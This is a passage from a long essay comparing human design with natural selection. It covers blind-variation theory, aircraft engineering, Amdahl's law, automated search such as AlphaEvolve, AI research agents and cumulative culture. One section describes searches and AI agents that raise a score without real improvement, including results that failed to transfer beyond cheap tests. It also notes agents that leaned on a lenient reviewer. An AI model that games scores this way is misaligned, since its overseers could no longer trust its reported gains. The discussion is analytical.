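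Lem said that the right formula would have spared the V2's builders all their wind-tunnel models. On Campbell's view, finding that formula would itself have taken failed guesses and experiments. Suppose it took 10,000 failures to find a formula that saves 100 tests on each later design. After 100 designs, the tests saved would equal the original failures. After 10,000 designs, the original failures would average one per design.

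On this view, selection and design differ in degree. Both rest on blind trials, but the designer has more past results to draw on. The theory's defenders assume this more than they demonstrate it. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell, explicitly postulates that earlier blind trials can explain every case of search that is not blind. Nobody seems to have traced a real theory all the way back through the failed attempts that led to it.

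Invention and selection also store different kinds of results. A rule fitted to fifty beams can predict how an unbuilt beam will bend. Past selection prepares a lineage much less well for new cases, as Parter's evolved circuits showed on unfamiliar kinds of task. The difference is one of degree, but it can be very large.

### Simonton's measure of sightedness

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton became the theory's main advocate in the 1980s. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), he says he regrets calling it "Darwinian" and treating "blind" as if it meant "random", which he thinks did the theory some harm. Campbell had done neither, and his 1960 article did not cite Darwin. The philosopher Alexander Bain had described invention as trial and error in 1855, before Darwin published his theory. Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's recommendation but,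 according to Simonton, never read it.

Neither Campbell nor his opponents had said exactly what would make an idea blind or sighted. Simonton tried to settle this with three numbers between 0 and 1, which he set out in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) and simplified later. They measure how likely the idea is to come to mind at the start (*p*), how useful it turns out to be (*u*), and how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand (*v*). Sightedness is *p* × *u* × *v*. Creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea has to be unlikely, useful and surprising.

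| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the standard formula on a quadratic equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fairly obvious idea, half expected to work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unusual idea, backed by a hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| A useful discovery made entirely by accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sightedness is a matter of degree under this measure, and the second row shows that an idea can be partly guided and still somewhat creative. In his later version, Simonton measures blindness by *v* alone.

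Simonton also simulated 10,000 imaginary ideas and found that the most sighted were the least creative. This result followed from his definition of creativity, which falls as *p* and *v* rise, and he admits that the theory can now look like a tautology. Creativity defined this way is also a poor guide to speed. An engineer who calculates a new bridge and knows for certain that it will stand scores zero for creativity, even though the calculation saves many tests.

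### The historical evidence

Simonton's theory predicts that if inventors cannot tell which ideas are good, they will discard many, find the good ones at no particular point in the sequence, and sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton finds both discarded ideas and returns to earlier ones in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Edison also discarded many candidates for a lamp filament, since one might meet several of his requirements but fail on durability. Galileo had no expertise in telescopic astronomy to guide him, because he was creating the subject.

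These cases fit the theory, but they would also fit a partly guided search. A designer whose shortlist contains the answer only half the time will discard many ideas and sometimes return to old ones. Simonton himself says single cases cannot confirm the theory. He proposes collecting a large, representative sample of well-documented discoveries, and says that if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity.

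He has given up the "equal-odds rule", which once looked like his best statistical evidence. Under this rule, the share of a person's works that succeed stays the same however many they produce. Later work contradicted the assumption behind it. The rule also counted finished works such as papers, which contain only the thoughts their authors kept, whereas Campbell's theory is about single thoughts. Kronfeldner adds that pooling many careers could produce a random-looking pattern regardless of how the scientists thought.

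Simonton also expects blind variation to matter more in the arts than in the physical sciences, where expertise is a better guide. Engineering is presumably closer to the physical sciences, so Picasso may be a poor example of how bridge designers work.

### The critics: guided guesses

The psychologist Robert Sternberg and the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta objected that creators' ideas are guided from the start. Sternberg cited comparisons of experts and novices, in which experts usually do better on problems that need a fairly creative solution. Dasgupta used historical cases. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued from computer models of discovery, which produce a lot of nonsense unless their programmers constrain the ideas they can generate.

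Maria Kronfeldner, a philosopher of science, made these objections precise by arguing that variation and selection are coupled in thought but not in biology. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas the knowledge a person uses to judge ideas also helps produce them.

Kronfeldner's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry and of benzene made a ring a plausible idea, and he later used the same knowledge to check it. She admits that nobody knows exactly what happened in Kekulé's mind, so she relies more on laboratory research, which has found no mechanism of creative thought that works without guidance from prior knowledge.

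Defenders have a good reply in Edward Stein and Peter Lipton's *Where guesses come from* (1989), which argues that the rules of thumb guiding a scientist's guesses are like biological preadaptations, older structures that make some later changes possible. Evolution also builds on its past, so perhaps neither process is entirely blind.

Kronfeldner answers that they have confused a bias left by past selection with a response to the present problem. Barnett's bacteria, for instance, kept switching type even on a plate where switching did not help them, whereas Kekulé guessed about benzene because that was the problem he was trying to solve. This seems the decisive point against treating thought and mutation as the same process, although it does not affect Campbell's claim about the *origin* of knowledge.

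A last possibility is that the blind trials are hidden. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas into huge numbers of combinations and passes on only the promising ones. If so, people need far more trials than they notice, and any count of a designer's trials would be too low. Colleen Seifert and colleagues tested a related prediction in 1995. The shuffling is supposed to happen during breaks from a problem, but longer breaks did not make insight more likely. Insight did become more likely when people had got stuck and then came across a chance clue. These results give little reason to believe in hidden shuffling, though they don't rule it out.

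Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides mostly agree on the facts. Campbell counts an idea as blind unless its success is guaranteed, whereas a biologist counts a variant as blind only if the problem had no influence on it. Kekulé's ring is blind by Campbell's definition because it could have been wrong, but not by the biologist's, because the problem he was working on influenced it.

### Vincenti's wings and propellers

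Engineering is a harder test than painting because records often show what the designers knew and what they tried. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, uses five episodes from the history of aircraft to build a model of variation and selection based partly on Campbell. According to McCarty's *the blind man's knowing* (2003), Vincenti took "blind" to describe exploratory work that is not random but lacks adequate guidance.

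The Davis wing is the episode that best fits Campbell's view. In 1937 an independent inventor, David Davis, offered Consolidated Aircraft an unusual wing profile. He had derived it from calculations that did not really explain why it should work. Its drag in a wind tunnel was surprisingly low, and Consolidated used it on the B-24 bomber without a correct theory of why it worked. The wing is an example of what Simonton calls a "lucky guess", an idea that succeeds although no one had sound reasons to expect it to.

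Even so, Davis submitted a wing to the tunnel rather than a random solid. Decades of earlier flight had already ruled out nearly every shape he might have drawn, so he was ignorant about only a small region of possible designs.

The propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University during the First World War were more orderly. Designers could not yet work out from theory which propeller would suit a given aircraft, so Durand and Lesley made families of models that differed in features such as blade pitch and width, and measured each one. Nothing about this was random, but Campbell would still call the search blind, because they could not say beforehand which model would do best. A critic would answer, just as accurately, that they chose those features because they knew that pitch and width mattered.

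If three features of a propeller each take four values, testing every combination requires 64 models. The engineers learn from the poor models as well as the best one, because the measurements show how performance changes with each feature. A designer can then use a chart of the results to estimate the performance of a propeller that falls between two of the models. Natural selection has no equivalent of this chart, because variants that die out leave no record of how they performed.

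Engineers with a good theory can still get surprising results. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti describes his tests of two wings at supersonic speed. Theory predicted less drag for the wing whose thickest line was further forward, but it had more. He and his colleagues had expected the tests to confirm the theory. When they didn't, the team knew roughly where to look for the cause, and suspected the thin layer of air next to the surface, which the theory left out.

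### What the dispute leaves open

Whether invention is blind does not settle how fast it is, because speed depends on how many candidates the searcher's knowledge has already ruled out. James Watson knew that one of four possible pairings of the DNA bases had to fit inside the double helix, so he needed at most four trials. Simonton counts that as blind search. Testing a thousand changes in no particular order to find the one that works is also blind search, but it takes about 500 trials on average.

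Thinking quickly would not by itself make design faster than natural selection. At the error rate Yudkowsky uses, a newborn mouse carries about 50 new mutations, so a population of 100,000 produces about five million in a four-month generation. A person who had one idea a minute, eight hours a day, would have fewer than 60,000 in that time. If those ideas were as unguided as mutations, most of them would do nothing, like most mutations, and the mice would produce nearly a hundred times as many variants.

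But a person can often reject an idea within a minute of having it, while natural selection takes many generations to spread or eliminate a mutation. People can also start from others' results. A mouse can pass a useful mutation only to its descendants, whereas an engineer who had never met Durand or Lesley could read their measurements and skip the tests. People would have both advantages even if every original discovery had been as blind as Campbell thought.

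## Why fast design depends on cheap tests

An engineer who rejects an idea within a minute of having it has still tested it, against a formula or a memory of something similar. Ideas that pass need a test that takes more time and money, such as a simulation, a scale model or a prototype. Every search spends resources on evaluation, meaning any test of how good a variant is.

Each test in natural selection takes a whole lifetime and provides very little information. If a mutation gives mice 3% more young on average, chance differences in family size hide the benefit in any single mouse. When family sizes vary at random around an average of one surviving offspring, a biologist would have to count the young of about 9,000 mice with the mutation and 9,000 without it to see the difference clearly.

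Each test in natural selection takes a lifetime, but many run in parallel. A population of 100,000 mice with a four-month generation completes about 800 lifetimes a day. An engineer who built and tested one prototype a day would run far fewer tests, so designers depend on tests that take much less time than a lifetime or provide much more information.

### The limit on faster thinking

Suppose a team spends ten hours on each design cycle, eight thinking and two testing. Even if the team could think infinitely fast, each cycle would still take two hours, making it only five times faster.

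If testing takes a fraction *f* of the cycle and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster. As *k* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*f*.

| Share of the cycle spent testing (*f*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking (1/*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
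| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company published in June 2026, gives an example from its own offices. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, the company's AI model, and human code review had become a new bottleneck. (Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.)

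The limit applies to the speed of one cycle, but a designer who thinks better as well as faster may need fewer cycles. If the team above also needed only a quarter as many, it would finish 20 times as fast. It could also run several tests at once, although this helps less when each idea depends on the result of the last test. Or it could find a cheaper test, as the Wright brothers did.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

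Orville and Wilbur Wright's 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, according to NASA. They had built one full-size glider for 1900 and another for 1901. At that rate, finding a better wing by building gliders would have taken a very long time.

The Wright brothers first tried a device made from a bicycle wheel, which suggested that something was wrong with the tables but was too crude to measure it. They then built a small wind tunnel from a square tube, a fan and a balance, followed by a larger one 16 inches (about 40 centimeters) across, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. They cut and hammered model wings from thin strips of steel in their bicycle shop, and read the lift and drag of each from a pointer on a dial. They tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, according to NPS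 History, whereas testing that many at one glider a year would have taken two centuries.

That comparison overstates the tunnel's advantage, because the brothers used most of those models to check and improve the tunnel. NASA says that after the quick tests they chose about 30 of their best designs for detailed study, changing one feature at a time. Testing even those 30 as gliders, at one a year, would have taken 30 years.

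The brothers used the results to design their 1902 glider, which overcame the problems of the earlier two, and the propellers of their 1903 aircraft. They still needed to fly the glider, because a steel strip fixed in a tunnel can show how much lift a wing produces but not whether a pilot can steer the aircraft.

### The Gossamer Condor

Paul MacCready, an American aeronautical engineer, found a cheap way to test full-size aircraft in flight. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer had offered a prize for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile apart and clear a ten-foot hurdle at the start and finish. In a 2003 interview for the Caltech Archives, MacCready recalled that teams had built perhaps a dozen aircraft, which tended to crash when they tried to turn. The British ones took six months to repair. In 1976 he decided to compete because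 he owed $100,000 and the prize was worth about that much.

His idea began with a calculation. A hang glider with a 30-foot wingspan needs about one and a quarter horsepower to stay up. Tripling the length and width of its wings without making the craft heavier would give it nine times the wing area. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the craft could fly at a third of the speed. Its drag would stay the same if it glided at the same angle, and power is drag times speed, so it would need a third of the power, about 0.4 horsepower, which a very good cyclist can produce.

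MacCready's team built the Gossamer Condor from thin aluminum tubes, wire and plastic film to keep it light. It made about 150 flights at Mojave, California, during the first winter. The longest lasted 40 seconds in December 1976 and two and a half minutes in January. On 23 August 1977 Bryan Allen, a cyclist, won the prize by flying for about seven and a half minutes. If each of those 150 flights had ended in a six-month repair, the repairs would have taken 75 years.

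Many of the Condor's flights ended in crashes, but the crashes were minor setbacks for the team. Once, in the final turn of the course, turbulence from a crop-dusting plane snapped the main spar and folded the wing. The builder Lambie (1978) judged in *Gossamer Condor* that the team could fix the damage in a few hours.

The easy tests of MacCready's aircraft seem to have been partly a lucky by-product of a good idea for saving weight. James Burke, a member of the team, wrote in a 1980 case study, reprinted by SoarTech, that the team chose the wire-braced structure to save weight, and that this structure also allowed the quick repairs he considers one of the keys to its success. MacCready's own account also starts from weight and power. However, the story is often told as if he had set out to build an aircraft that was quick to repair. A company profile by Moncourtois (2020), in *Gossamer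 Condor*, quotes a writer who says that MacCready replaced the problem of human-powered flight with the problem of building a plane "that could be rebuilt in hours, not months".

The Condor also flew at about ten miles an hour, a few feet above the ground, so a crash rarely endangered anyone. Its designers could therefore learn from crashes in a way that airliner designers cannot.

Cheap test flights alone did not solve the hardest problem, turning. The team tried spoilers, rudders and ailerons, but the aircraft flew straight on or slid to the ground. Whenever its huge, light wings tilted, they had to move air with about four times the aircraft's mass. Computer calculations suggested this, and MacCready confirmed it within five minutes by pushing a three-foot balsa model around his swimming pool. The team then narrowed the wingtips.

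The second part of the solution was to twist the wings in the opposite direction from a normal aircraft. Several team members had suggested wing twisting early on, but MacCready had assumed, without calculating, that such gentle turns would not need it. By then another test flight cost very little, so faster or better thinking would have helped a lot.

At least one of the team's decisions also worked much like selection. The team built a thicker wing that looked smoother but flew worse, and Burke writes that neither theory nor observation explained why. They put the old wing back on.

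### Drugs, where the decisive test is slow

The decisive test of a medicine is a trial in people, which can take years, so drug companies cannot quickly change a failed drug and test it again. Most of the work before the trial is an attempt to predict its result from cells, animals and chemistry.

Those earlier steps have become far cheaper, but the industry has become less productive. In an essay for the OECD, Jack Scannell reports that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. In 2012 he and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's Law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's Law (the steady improvement of computer chips). The figures stop at 2010, so they don't show whether the decline has continued.

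Scannell has since focused on how well screening tests and disease models predict what happens in patients. A biographical note in the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* calls this "perhaps the major productivity bottleneck".

A cheap test helps little if it is inaccurate. Suppose one compound in 1,000 would work in patients, and a laboratory screen passes 90% of the compounds that would work and 10% of those that would not. Out of 10,000 compounds, it passes nine good ones and 999 bad ones, so a company needs about 112 clinical trials for each success. Screening ten times as many compounds would not change that number, but improving the screen so that only 1% of the bad compounds pass would reduce it to about 12.

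Scannell also considers economic, regulatory and organizational causes, so poor prediction probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But the industry's history suggests that cheaper tests don't always speed up design.

### Searches with automatic scoring

Software is close to the opposite extreme, because a computer can often score a program without human help. At one second per program, a single machine can score 86,400 programs a day. In 2023 Google DeepMind applied FunSearch, which paired a language model that wrote programs with an automatic evaluator, to open problems in mathematics.

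Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) works in much the same way on larger pieces of code. A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. A language model then "mutates" some of the better programs found so far (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system compiles and scores the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to its collection (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). It also keeps some variety in the collection so the search does not settle too early on one kind of program.

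The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved data-center scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler output. A computer can measure or simulate the result in each case.

Other groups can build similar systems and compare them on the same problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. AlphaEvolve itself was not available for the comparison, so the two systems may not have had the same budget.

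Automatic scoring still takes work, but people do most of it before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. If a team needs three months to write a good evaluator and the search then takes two days, even an infinitely fast search would shorten the project by only about 2%. The reduction would be much larger if the team reused the evaluator for later searches.

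Anthropic's training-code task shows how much a model can speed up code once the scoring is in place. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster.

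Each test also takes less time as Claude speeds up the code. If the original code took an hour to run, code that is 52 times faster takes just over a minute, so Claude can try the next change sooner.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. It recommends comparing models with each other, and with the human, on the same task. That comparison is useful, but it leaves out how long Claude worked and how far a person could get in a month. Anthropic also tested its own models. Still, a rise from three to 52 in eleven months on one fixed task is good evidence that models have become much better at this kind of search.

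### Research without an automatic score

Much research has no score that a program can try to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data that differs from the data it was meant for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for running experiments.

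The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers fixed. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A shortage of tests or money does not explain this. Both agents spent less than half their budget for using the model. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tried them on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. The experiments were cheap enough, but the agents did not know which ones would settle the question.

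The agents could also ask AI reviewers to evaluate their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

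The stricter reviewers look better, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether those reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected anything. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right both times. Researchers would also have to test the reviewers on good papers to find out.

The study has other limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a well-defined score. If most of it depends on improving a score, the training-code task may be the better guide.

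### Passing a test without the improvement

A test measures something that usually correlates with what the designer wants. A search keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the design. In IBM's search for quantum codes, for instance, the high-scoring codes found by random mutation could not correct a single error.

This gets worse as the search gets larger, even if nobody cheats and the test is right on average. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two have the same spread. Among 1,000 candidates, on average half of the top scorer's lead over the typical candidate comes from error. If the errors have three times the spread of quality, nine tenths of the lead comes from error.

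Conference peer review is vulnerable in this way. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The developer can then announce the acceptance and leave out the rejections.

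A score can also be accurate where the designer measures it and misleading elsewhere. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on training a strong AI model under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The improvement was real on the small models the agents could test cheaply, but the method did not transfer cleanly to the larger models the company deploys, which were the ones it wanted to improve.

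Designers usually protect themselves with a second, slower test for the few best candidates. The Wrights, for example, tested what they had learned in the wind tunnel by building a glider. This works, but it again limits how much faster thinking can help. If a team scores 1,000 candidates at a minute each and then spends a week checking each of the ten best, one after another, the scoring takes about 17 hours and the checking takes ten weeks, so speeding up the first test would save less than a day.

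## How much of designers' speed comes from inherited knowledge

The Wright brothers tested more than 200 model wings in about two months, but other people had already invented steel, fans and gliders, in some cases centuries earlier. A comparison with natural selection that counts only the two months leaves out that earlier work.

People pass on knowledge and techniques and add to them across generations, until the result goes beyond what one person could invent. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. If most of designers' speed comes from it, foresight deserves less credit than Vinge and Yudkowsky give it.

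### What one person can invent

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where the winter months average −25 to −35 °C and there is no wood to burn. The Inuit there carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, so they made short, thin bows that curved backwards. They lashed a web of sinew along the back of each bow, probably because no glue would hold in the cold and damp.

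In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two British ships at King William Island. His men had a three-year supply of food, an extensive library and two years to learn how to live there, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived there for almost a thousand years, taught him to sew clothes from skins, drive dog sleds and catch seals, and his expedition survived both winters.

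The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men and Amundsen had six, and hunting that supports seven people may not support a hundred. Still, Franklin's men starved on an island whose main harbor has an Inuit name meaning "lots of fat", so a lack of animals was not the whole problem.

### How copying adds up

Copying takes less effort than inventing, but Boyd and colleagues argue that this alone would not make a population better at adapting. If copying only saved effort, copiers would multiply until many were copying outdated techniques from other copiers. They would then lose their advantage, and the average person would do no better than in a population where nobody copied.

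A population gains from copying only if copying helps it find more useful techniques, which can happen when improvements accumulate. Suppose a bowyer can make ten improvements in a lifetime. Without copying, each generation starts again and ends with ten. With copying, the tenth generation starts with 90 and ends with 100. Improving a decent bow is also easier than designing one from nothing, because about half of all very small changes to an imperfect bow make it better, whereas large changes rarely do.

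People also choose whom to copy. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours and is thicker, less tapered and differently laced, you can copy all three features without knowing that only the lacing matters. Someone who copies the shape from the best bowyer and the lacing from the best hunter may make a better bow than either of theirs without inventing anything.

Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters in West Greenland developed a kayak keel. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern, copying a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied him anyway. They were embarrassed by how crude their plates were and hid them below the waterline, where they worked. Hunters refined the resulting keel over the next 50 years. By comparison,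 a gene with a 3% advantage would need about 19,000 years to spread through 100,000 people.

Reimer was a designer, because he had a problem in mind and a reason to think a rudder would solve it. But his version worked badly, and the people who made it work were trying to hide a poor copy.

### Losing a technology

Copying can also go backwards, because most copies are worse than the original. Suppose every learner in a group tries to copy the best bowyer, and the copies are on average 10% worse, with a standard deviation of 4%. The next generation then copies the best of those copies. The expected result depends on how many learners there are:

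| Learners in the group | Best copy, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% worse |
| 100 | about the same |
| 1,000 | 3% better |
| 10,000 | 5% better |

Over ten generations, the group of 20 loses more than a fifth of its skill and the group of 1,000 gains about a third, although the people in both are equally clever. Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), designs are more likely to improve from one set of participants to the next when groups are larger or partly connected, and when people can teach or talk to each other.

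Henrich used a model of this kind to explain why Tasmania's tool kit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. He thought too few people remained to keep up the more difficult skills. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have dropped tools that were no longer worth the effort. They gave up eating fish, for instance, which would make sense if seals provided more food for the same effort. Middle Eastern traders similarly gave up carts once they had camels. When archaeologists find fewer kinds of tools, they cannot easily tell whether people forgot how to make the missing ones or stopped wanting them.

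The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better-documented case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and the three-pronged fishing spear called a leister. They remembered these things but could not make them, so they went without caribou and caught few fish, although the streams were full of char. In about 1862 a group from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. So they had wanted the tools all along, but in 40 years had not been able to reinvent them from memory.

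### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Boyd and colleagues claim that people often do not know why their best tools work. Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested this claim with an experiment in Lille. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024).

The students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one meter long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions. A wheel with its weights near the hub is easier to spin, and one with extra weight high on the correct side gets a better start. The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel rolled with each.

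Across 14 chains, the first student in each chain averaged 123.6 meters an hour on their last try and the fifth averaged 145.7, an 18% gain. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154. After their tries, the students judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first student in a chain got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth got 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the hub and the off-center weight. Students whose theory covered only one of these mostly explored that one, and understood the other less well than students who had received no theory.

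No one in the experiment had 25 tries alone, so we cannot tell from it whether a chain does better than one persistent person. Each chain tried 25 of the wheel's 20,736 possible arrangements, and intuition guided the students' choices. They tended to put extra weight where it would help the wheel start, and Derex and his colleagues think this sped up the improvement.

The French psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud put much more weight on such intuition. They call it technical reasoning, the ability to think without words about how physical objects behave and apply the lesson to new situations. When Osiurak's group ran the wheel experiment in Lyon, people who worked with the wheel understood it better than people who did not, even if they had inherited nothing from others.

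Högberg and colleagues then ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. The written theories improved from the first to the fourth person in a chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test, which asked participants to compare ten pairs of wheels, were related to neither theory quality nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practiced building wheels, not comparing them. This is a fair criticism of the Lille result, but each participant also read the previous person's theory, so the theories, like the wheels, could have improved through copying.

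Evidence from real tools is similarly mixed. In a study covered by ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bowyers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows for a living. They compared the bowyers' beliefs with engineering research on how changing one feature of a bow affects the others. The bowyers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones. People can therefore make good bows without a complete theory of how bows work, though everyone interviewed had a partial one.

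### The case for reasoning

Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that other animals' defenses, such as armor and poison, evolve over many generations, whereas people can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime by working through cause and effect in a mental model. Vinge made much the same argument when he said that humans can run "what-if's" in their heads.

Pinker takes his example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters found a burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, smoked it with material from old termite nests, and sealed the other exits. They dug several holes and missed. One man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the surface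 to measure the distance. They dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

The vine trick is an excellent example of foresight, which natural selection lacks. But it improved only the last step of the hunt, and the hunters may well have inherited their knowledge of the insects and the termite nests. Pinker himself says that some of the reasoning came from earlier generations and some was improvised. He also thinks that language lets people pass on what they learn, so he and Boyd differ mainly over how much a single mind contributes.

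Some techniques seem impossible for one person to work out without chemistry. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which does serious harm over the long term even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who skipped a step of the traditional processing would notice nothing wrong for a long time. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020), such practices have to survive in spite of individual intelligence, because people reasoning for themselves would be tempted to skip the extra work.

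Other improvements are hard to explain by small changes and copying. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* contrasts the spear-thrower, which works as a lever, with the bow, which also stores energy in bent wood. Lengthening or thinning a spear-thrower will never turn it into a bow. Somebody had to notice, by reasoning or by accident, that bent wood springs back, and see a use for it.

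Understanding also matters when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that a person who copies a technique without knowing why it works may be stuck when the usual material runs out. An engineer with a formula for bending beams can switch from oak to steel by changing one number.

### Copying between species

If a gene could spread only through its own reproduction, as Yudkowsky's essay has it, no species could copy another's improvements.

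Mammals get their genes almost entirely from their parents, but many bacteria also carry plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass from one cell to another, sometimes to a different species. Genes for antibiotic resistance have spread this way among bacteria that cause quite different diseases.

In a small population, a helpful mutation takes far longer to arise than to spread. If mice could pick up a helpful gene from another species in this way, they would skip most of that wait. They could also cross a fitness valley in one step, because mutations like the grazing animal's two leg mutations could arrive together on one piece of DNA. Most transferred genes would still be lost by chance, and any that survived would need hundreds of generations to spread.

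A person can compare ten bows and copy the best, but a bacterium cannot look for the gene it needs. It receives whatever a neighboring cell passes on, useful or not, and the gene has to work in its new host without adjustment.

| Channel | Source of the copy | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in mammals | Two parents | A random half of each parent's genes |
| Gene exchange in bacteria | Neighboring cells, sometimes of another species | A few genes, useful or not |
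| Imitation | Anyone the learner can watch | A chosen technique, with errors |
| Writing | Any author, living or dead | Whatever the author put into words |
| Software | Anyone who shares a file | An exact working copy |

In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich say that culture produces well-adapted tools much more rapidly than genes do. But they also say that, until recently, human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals with little intelligence and no cultural learning. On that view, the advantage of human design for most of history was its speed and variety, not the intricacy of its products.

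### Shared content or better minds

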